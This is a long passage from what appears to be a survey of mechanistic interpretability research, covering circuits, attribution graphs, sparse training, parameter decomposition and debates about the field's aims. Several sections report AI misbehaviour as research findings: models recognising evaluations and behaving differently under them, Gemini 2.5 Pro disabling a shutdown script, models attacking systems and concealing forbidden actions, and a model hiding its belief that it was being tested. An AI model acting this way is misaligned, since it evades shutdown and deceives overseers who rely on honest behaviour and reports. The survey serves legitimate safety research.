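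Another way to test whether circuit analysis scales is to follow one circuit through models of different sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched automatically for the circuits that perform four simple tasks, including IOI, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at many points in training.

Name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens in all the models that learned IOI, around the time the models learned the task. Which heads served as name movers then changed during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, while other heads took over.

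To see whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected heads. The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed stable through training and were also high in the larger models.

The circuits differed in detail. The smallest had no duplicate-token heads. Heads that lower the logits of repeated names hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they suppressed the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, so understanding the small version would leave parts of the larger one unexplained. The general plan of the IOI circuit seems to transfer across sizes of Pythia, but a list of heads does not transfer even between two points in one training run. Small models could do all four tasks, and Tigges and colleagues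 expect that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

### From heads to features

Whole heads and MLP layers are rough units of analysis, since each does many unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built circuits out of features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which produces attribution graphs like the one for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

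**A replacement model.** Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders to predict the outputs of the MLP layers. Theirs are cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the strengths of the features there, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Replacing all the MLP layers with these predictions gives a more readable model, but not a very accurate one. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the prompts that the original got right without being very confident.

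**A version for one prompt.** The researchers then correct the replacement model for the prompt they want to study. They add an error node wherever a transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The result matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error nodes make the match exact by absorbing everything the transcoders miss, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the answer.

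**A graph.** With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of the earlier feature and w_(s→t) the weight of the connection. If one feature has strength 4 and weight 0.5, and another has strength 3 and weight −0.5, they contribute 2 and −1.5. The contributions from all features, input tokens and error nodes add up exactly to the later feature's input.

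A short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program keeps those that most influence the output, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes and losing a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers intervene on the original model by suppressing or adding features and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

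Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

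### Planning a rhyme

In Lindsey and colleagues' most striking example, Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

The graph instead showed that features for the rhyme sound at "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features contributed to the final word, "rabbit", and, through features for making comparisons, to the earlier word "like".

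Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding one for "green". This changed the last word only when they intervened at the line break. They also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. It usually wrote a new line to fit the word. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green".

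The rewritten lines are the best evidence for planning. If the added feature only made the model more likely to say "green", we would not expect the rest of the line to lead up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

The researchers say an experienced person can often spot the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, though checking takes longer. That is much faster than the months people spent on ten curve detectors. But the published examples come from the prompts on which the method worked well, which were about a quarter of the total.

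Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the prompt-specific model predicts the effects of interventions on the original model in general. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew considerably over later layers, so a long chain of steps in a graph needs its own intervention test.

### What fixed attention hides

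The most serious gap is attention. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but it leaves out the matching of the second "Aunt" with the first, which is the central step in an induction head.

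They had the same trouble with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the label "(B)" but did not show how the model identified B as correct, which Lieberum and colleagues had begun to explain in Chinchilla. The newer method would also be poorly suited to the IOI circuit, because its S-inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend. In this respect the method is a step backwards, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge for induction.

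Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features. The number of pairs makes this difficult, since any feature at the current position could interact with any feature at an earlier one. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a few shared directions in a head's queries and keys, and find that high attention scores arise when features align in these directions.

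*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. After this training, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions accounted for 90 percent of one feature's effect on another. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the way the original did.

### Tests outside Anthropic

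Other researchers can now make these graphs. *circuit-tracer* is a free program for building attribution graphs and testing them by intervention, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) trains the transcoders. It trained a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for a Llama model with a billion weights in 17 hours on eight specialised chips.

Rhyming has become a popular test. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reproduced planning in the open Qwen3 models and argues that it develops as models get larger. Ameisen led the original work on the method, so this is not a fully independent check. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, which need no transcoders, on 1,000 couplets. In larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the probes could read information about the coming rhyme better at the line break than at later positions in the line. This shows only that the information is present,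 not that the models use it, but its location matches the one found in the graphs.

The Haiku experiment is hard to repeat exactly. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied the same intervention to open models a hundred to a thousand times smaller, with transcoders that had far fewer features. The researchers could not compute attribution graphs for these transcoders, so they chose features by the words those features tend to produce. This method can miss a plan that the model stores in another form.

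It is also uncertain whether transcoders are the right parts to build graphs from. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did better on all their measures than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It also distinguishes how closely a transcoder matches each MLP layer's output from how closely the whole model behaves like the original once transcoders replace the layers. The second measure is more relevant for a circuit, because small errors in each layer can add up to a different answer.

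## Reading the weights themselves: sparse training and parameter decomposition

Olah and colleagues set out to read InceptionV1's weights, but most later work on large models has explained activations instead. Sparse autoencoders describe activations directly, and transcoders learn to predict them. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* attributes this shift to the weights looking like enormous, inscrutable matrices.

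Activations change with the input, so what researchers learn from them is certain to hold only for the texts they chose. A correct account of the weights would also cover texts nobody thought to try. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) adds that finding a feature in the activations does not reveal which weights create or use it. Someone who wants to repair a model by editing its weights needs to know which weights those are.

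But weights can mislead too. In the sparse autoencoder example, three directions were spread evenly over a plane. If one part of a network writes along the first direction and a later part reads along the second, a connection of −0.5 links them, even if the two features never occur in the same text. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, calls such connections interference weights. They look like part of an algorithm but do nothing useful, so researchers still need data to find out which connections matter.

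### Training with few connections

If superposition is what makes the weights hard to read, one remedy is to give each neuron too few connections to take part in it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers like this on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

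They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every neuron and every channel (a single number in the residual stream or in an attention head's queries, keys or values). This training balanced the loss on the task against the number of parts left on, and parts that were switched off were held at their average activation. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent.

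### How the model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit for choosing the right mark has two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is practically constant, so the last position always attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

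For example, if the opening mark gets 96 percent of the attention, the head outputs about 0.96 for a double mark and −0.96 for a single one. The sign determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It performs the task almost perfectly when the researchers hold the rest of the model at its average activations, and the model does badly when they ablate only the circuit. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that Gao and colleagues think someone could have traced the circuit without starting from the task.

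A second circuit, for closing nested lists, estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had used their explanation to find an error they had not known about, which is better evidence than a small circuit alone. However, this circuit was harder to isolate because its six channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network.

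### What sparsity costs

Circuits in the sparse models were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but a higher loss, while widening a model with the same number of nonzero weights reduced both. The researchers could not keep the circuits this simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

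Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The fastest circuits on AI chips multiply whole blocks of numbers, and when the nonzero weights are scattered, each block is mostly zeros. Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

The researchers tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones with bridges, small learned maps between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two models, switching from one to the other partway through, and rewarded the sparse model when the mixture predicted the same tokens as the dense one. In one test, they changed the sparse model's quotation-type channel from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in a four-layer dense model. The dense model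 then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on the ends of lines of code had a weaker effect. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two hand-picked channels, which isn't enough to show that the models work alike throughout.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning also found circuits for behaviour the model did not have. In an invented task, the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit that got this right more than 95 percent of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 in the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she".

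In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The names used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. On same-gender pairs, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, so it could not have been relying on this shortcut, but many pruned circuits were almost always wrong because they relied on it.

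Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori also set removed parts to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller but possibly less faithful. The string circuit may therefore be more reliable than these examples, and the bracket prediction is more reliable still because it was confirmed in the unpruned model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task, so it can miss what a weight does on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) instead examines when a single weight matters across text like the model's training data. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set the weight to zero, collected the places where predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python rules describing those places.

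To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 1, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 9.5, the inverse is 0.05. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.9 here. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions.

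They chose each rule on one sample of text and tested it on others. The stricter test required a reliably high average over ten new samples:

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 5.0% | 0.4% |

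These are percentages of the nonzero weights in the sample. The study's abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, titled *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives only the higher figures. The stricter figures make the sparse models look less readable but show a larger advantage over dense models.

One weight in the Python model mattered at the words "import" and "from". In a neuron that responded to numbers, separate input weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, which the label "detects numbers" would have hidden. Most rules just listed particular tokens. The percentages differed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so even a weight that passes is far from fully explained.

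### The objection from legible training

A network trained to be easy to interpret may reveal little about networks trained only to perform well. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the two are similar. Their sparse and dense models tended to do poorly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. But networks can produce the same outputs with different algorithms, as the clock and pizza networks did for addition.

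Gao's other reply, which does not depend on similarity, is that fully interpreting even a model as capable as GPT-3 could greatly help in developing a general theory of cognition. It appears in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a forum post with the same title as the paper. The argument is reasonable, since no one has ever had a complete explanation of a system that writes fluent prose. But no such interpretable model exists yet, and the argument does not help someone decide whether a particular commercial model is safe. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the Alignment Forum version of the post, asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons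 and two attention channels.

As a compromise that takes less compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. They also admit that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

### Splitting ordinary weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition avoids the objection by starting from a network already trained in the ordinary way. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines the aim as finding components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. An earlier version from the same year, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was harder to scale.

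The current versions split each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

Wx = Σ_c (v_c · x) u_c

Piece c measures how far the activation x points along v_c and outputs u_c scaled by that amount. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can work on features in superposition. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token. If the prediction is right, removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, should barely change the model's output.

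It matters that the pieces can be removed in any combination, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Both would seem unnecessary in a test that only removed them together, but removing just one changes the logit by 3. The stochastic method therefore removes a random fraction of each piece. With 100 such pairs, however, the random changes largely cancel and typically total about 12, whereas removing the worst combination changes the logit by 300.

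In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a search for the most damaging combination and called the result VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). Earlier versions had recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including some spread over several neurons, heads or layers and some that worked on features in superposition. They had also found induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial induction task. On real language models, researchers had got only as far as one layer of GPT-2 small.

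### A four-layer language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, decomposing the 28 million outside its token tables. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position.

Many of the pieces were readable. One detected the eyes of emoticons. When the researchers edited it to write the direction for "o" instead, the model completed emoticons as shocked faces, without further training. Two others, one in the queries and one in the keys, made several heads attend to the previous token. This is an advance on attribution graphs, which at first copied attention patterns without explaining them.

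The reconstruction is less impressive. The original model's loss was 2.71, and the loss with all the pieces was 2.72. With only the pieces judged necessary, it rose to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12 percent of its training. VPD also withstood a short search for damaging combinations but not a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance would not be desirable, and a commenter in a forum discussion of Drori's work noted that an unrestricted search can break faithful circuits by exploiting random noise. Still, it is unclear how much resistance is enough.

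Some pieces also seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activation pointed along v_c or against it. Cammarata dealt with the same pattern in neurons by counting the positive and negative sides separately.

In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team said the approach was "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. A commenter worried that it relies on each piece mattering only rarely, whereas the circuits behind deception might be active much of the time. The team replied that the previous-token pieces are in use at almost every token, but conceded that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if all were always active.

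### Larger models

Cao and colleagues tested VPD on one matrix in each of three larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. With VPD's pieces, the language model was right 37 percent of the time for GPT-2 small, 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 22 percent for Qwen-3-8B. Their own method, ASPD, which ties each piece to a feature in the activations and learns from the matrix's output, scored 68, 62 and 57 percent.

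Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also found that VPD in its original form could not reproduce a single matrix well enough for their comparisons. They may not have gotten the best results from VPD, since they were proposing a rival method, SWD, which approximates each matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros.

| Method | Largest model decomposed throughout | Largest model in which one matrix was decomposed |
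|---|---|---|
| VPD | 67 million weights | Qwen-3-8B, with pieces near chance |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small | Qwen-3-8B |
| SWD | GPT-2 small | Qwen3.5-27B |

None of these decompositions covers the token tables. One matrix is a tiny part of a 27-billion-weight model, so the results on GPT-2 small are more informative. In that model, ASPD found pieces that matched the known circuit for indirect objects. Removing one pair of pieces, from the queries and keys of an S-inhibition head, largely suppressed the head's attention to the repeated name. This shows in the weights what Wang and colleagues had inferred from activations. However, some pieces were too broad, such as one that stood for any token after a name rather than the token after "John".

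Yan and colleagues replaced all of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices, but errors built up across the layers, so they had to train the remaining weights further. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for a comparable model built with Gao and colleagues' method, and used less than 1 percent as much text. After the extra training, though, the pieces no longer exactly describe the original weights.

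One version of SWD uses no text. On one GPT-2 matrix, with three quarters of the connections removed, it stayed closer to the original weights than the version that uses activations, with an error of 37 percent compared with 42 percent. But the version that uses activations preserved the model's predictions better, because it used its few connections to capture the directions found in the model's activations on real text.

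## How the research community formed and then changed its aims

Much of the work on circuits, sparse autoencoders and weight decomposition came from people who took up interpretability because they were worried about advanced AI. Academic language researchers had already been looking inside language models for years, and at first the two groups knew little of each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe tell the history of both groups, partly as insiders, since they had published as part of the older one.

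### The academics

Around 2016, researchers in natural language processing began publishing detailed studies of what recurrent networks had learned about grammar. Many of these researchers struggled to find an audience until transformers became dominant and more people wanted to know how such models worked. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The association gave interpretability its own track at its main conference in 2020.

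These researchers trained probes, mapped where attention heads attend and searched for neurons that followed sentiment or syntax, and many checked their findings by intervening on the network. They also debated questions that safety researchers would later revisit, such as whether correlation is enough evidence and how much a powerful probe works out by itself. Hewitt and Liang's test with random tags came out of the debate over probes.

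### The safety researchers

Olah and several colleagues turned from vision to language in 2021, and many of the people who followed them had no background in language processing, or even in machine learning. They often joined because of the argument that language models could threaten human survival and that understanding the models better would lower the risk. Until the middle of 2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would help others build more dangerous systems. Many academics did not know that this research existed, though the researchers may have taken their absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

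In their own accounts, the newcomers put less weight on method. Neel Nanda gave no strict definition of mechanistic interpretability in his popular 2022 guide to the field, and said that it "feels distinct" because of its culture, its taste in research and its approach to evidence. Amodei's history of the field begins with vision models and moves on to Anthropic's work on language. One of his main concerns is undetected deception, and someone with that concern might not think to look for help in papers about grammar, although those papers used much the same methods.

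The new group could also train and pay people. Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has been a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at many elite universities discuss mechanistic interpretability over free meals.

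### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

As the groups mixed, people began to use the word "mechanistic" in different ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four:

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Research by people from the safety-linked community |
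| Broad cultural | Any research on interpretability, especially of language models |

If a university linguist trains a probe to read parts of speech from a model's activations without intervening on the model, the study is mechanistic in the two broad senses of the word but not in the two narrow ones.

Some researchers want an even stricter technical meaning, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads fail this test because an explanation would also have to cover how the model detects a repeating pattern and how attending to an earlier token leads to a prediction of the next one. Of the networks people have decoded, the one for modular addition comes closest to passing.

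The cultural meaning led to some odd classifications. In his guide, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper he credited with the technique, which had used it to edit facts in a language model. Olah had chosen the name partly to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which rely on gradients, but by 2023 mechanistic researchers were also using gradients to estimate which parts of a model mattered. Jacob Andreas, who had long studied language models, wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly about the authors' social network.

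### Rediscovery and the spread of the label

When safety researchers began to publish at academic conferences, language researchers publicly complained that the newcomers were repeating old work. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's representations, but said that it ignored about five years of research on the subject. Andreas joked that it was the time of year when "we reinvent probing again". Activation patching is another example of repeated work, since two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020, two years before the paper that Nanda's guide credited.

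The complaints have some substance. Zhang and Bowman showed in 2018 that a probe can do well on an untrained network, but not until 2025 did Heap and colleagues show how far the same problem affected automatic scores for sparse autoencoders on large models. The newcomers did add new results, though. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the work on induction heads explained how pairs of attention heads interact, whereas earlier research had described individual heads.

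Despite the friction, many language researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Students wanted to do this kind of research, and funders wanted to pay for it. Alexander Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, noticed that people about to start a PhD were most excited about it. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues published an agenda of open problems whose authors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and EleutherAI, and academics from MIT, Harvard and Northeastern.

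The older group still made more use of linguistics and automata theory, while the newer one paid more attention to circuits and to Anthropic's publications. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that safety researchers might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, and that the field could lose some of its generous funding as a result.

### Google DeepMind turns to proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to pragmatic interpretability. They use the second term to mean working directly on problems that must be solved for AGI to turn out well. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

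Their leading example came from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and at choosing the most ethical action in them. Jack Lindsey's team therefore subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. This made the model less aware of the tests, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Nobody had to work out how the model recognised a test. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken a lot of effort to develop, had not produced a better direction for this purpose.

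The DeepMind researchers gave several reasons for the change. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and the useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding. AI was advancing quickly, which made it possible to study some safety problems for the first time and left less time to solve them. They had also found it easy to fool themselves. For much of 2024 they had improved sparse autoencoders by lowering the reconstruction error, but could not say how low it had to be or what a given error meant for someone using the tool. They felt they had learned more from practical tests, such as the attempt to detect harmful requests.

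They now start from a goal that matters for future systems and look for a proxy task on current models that gives objective feedback. Success on a good proxy would make them believe they were closer to the goal. The task can itself be about understanding. In one study they cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who had not been told the goal tried to find it.

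They let researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, but say researchers should then show that what they found helps with some task, even one chosen afterwards. DeepMind's team aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is promising. Anyone who wants more time should set a new limit, but only once.

The other main rule is to try simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told that it would be shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. By reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers traced this apparent self-preservation to confusion over which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown had priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

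Much of the field was built on research into toy models and GPT-2 small. The team does not consider these models good defaults for exploration, because it is too easy to study quirks in them that do not generalise. It thinks projects on them can still be worthwhile, but only with a convincing connection to an important goal. This is a harsh standard for exploratory work. Nanda's own study of modular addition had no practical task when it began, but it later gave Kantamneni and Tegmark the idea of looking for circles in GPT-J.

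### Anthropic changes its priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels.

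Lindsey says models' outputs and written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. That makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

Researchers also had more incidents to investigate, because Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find the cause of such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the decision. Anthropic's team had put a lot of its recent effort into these investigations. It also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour. These are good reasons to want answers soon,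 but they don't show that full understanding is impossible.

Two papers from 2026 give examples of other levels of description. In July, Gurnee and colleagues reported that language models have a small, privileged set of representations that the models can put into words and use in flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. They found these representations using the Jacobian lens.

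*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a passage of text in place of the list of coefficients.

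This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but they became more informative as it went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods, which was necessary because a fluent description can sound right without being true, much as a saliency map can look right on a randomised network. Even a true description of an activation does not explain how the weights produced that activation.

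Anthropic kept decomposing networks while its priorities shifted. In *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Purvi Goel and colleagues predicted which features would steer a model's behaviour from the features' connections to later parts of the model. The June edition included work from Anthropic's fellowship programme on sparse autoencoders that use averages over turns in a conversation. Shone and Dunlap published their work on neurons in November, and Shone took part through the same programme. Practical safety work has not replaced everything else, since Lindsey also lists the basic science of model cognition and generalisation among the team's current subjects.

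The two companies still disagree about how to choose research. According to DeepMind's researchers, Lindsey considers objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way. His team prefers to start with an interesting question and try many tools until it understands what is happening. The DeepMind researchers think this approach has worked unusually well for Lindsey's team, but they doubt that most researchers could copy it.

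### Can an explanation be short enough?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers in May 2025 that mechanistic interpretability was the wrong approach. They see neural networks as complex systems, in which a huge number of weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part has. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

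Their main argument is that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation that someone can keep in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation would fill about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to be at least a billion times shorter. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A summary would also leave out rare cases that follow no simple rule, and those are often the dangerous ones.

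They also find little encouragement in the record of earlier methods. One of their examples is a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model. Researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, but when they used another collection of text, different kinds of sentences activated it most.

The argument about length is a problem for anyone who expects to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but reverse engineers understand large programs by looking up the part they need. Elhage and colleagues had similarly compared their grasp of a one-layer model to knowing how to query a database. The objection about rare cases is harder to answer. The "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla followed a simple rule until Lieberum and colleagues changed the answer labels. However, an explanation can also reveal a rare case. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict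 correctly that long nested lists would mislead the model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of failures is also less damaging than it looks, because it includes saliency maps, which Olah was trying to get away from. They called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" several months before Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success of that work does not refute them, because it used a steering vector, and steering is very close to representation engineering, the approach they favour. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them. The paper that Belinkov criticised for ignoring earlier research was an early example of this approach.

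### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, speaking for himself, not his team. He compared simple experiments on a model to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer can build up a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's state directly and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this direct view matters most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might either share its developers' goals or be pretending to.

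Gao also expects future AI to differ a lot from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. He compares using a method without that knowledge to changing random settings until broken software runs again.

Gao believes that ambitious research can measure its progress too. One test is to replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations and see whether the model performs worse. Another is causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs whenever an explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them gradually stricter. Gao admits that this creates a bad incentive, because a result that meets a higher standard may look no more impressive than an older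 result that met a lower one.

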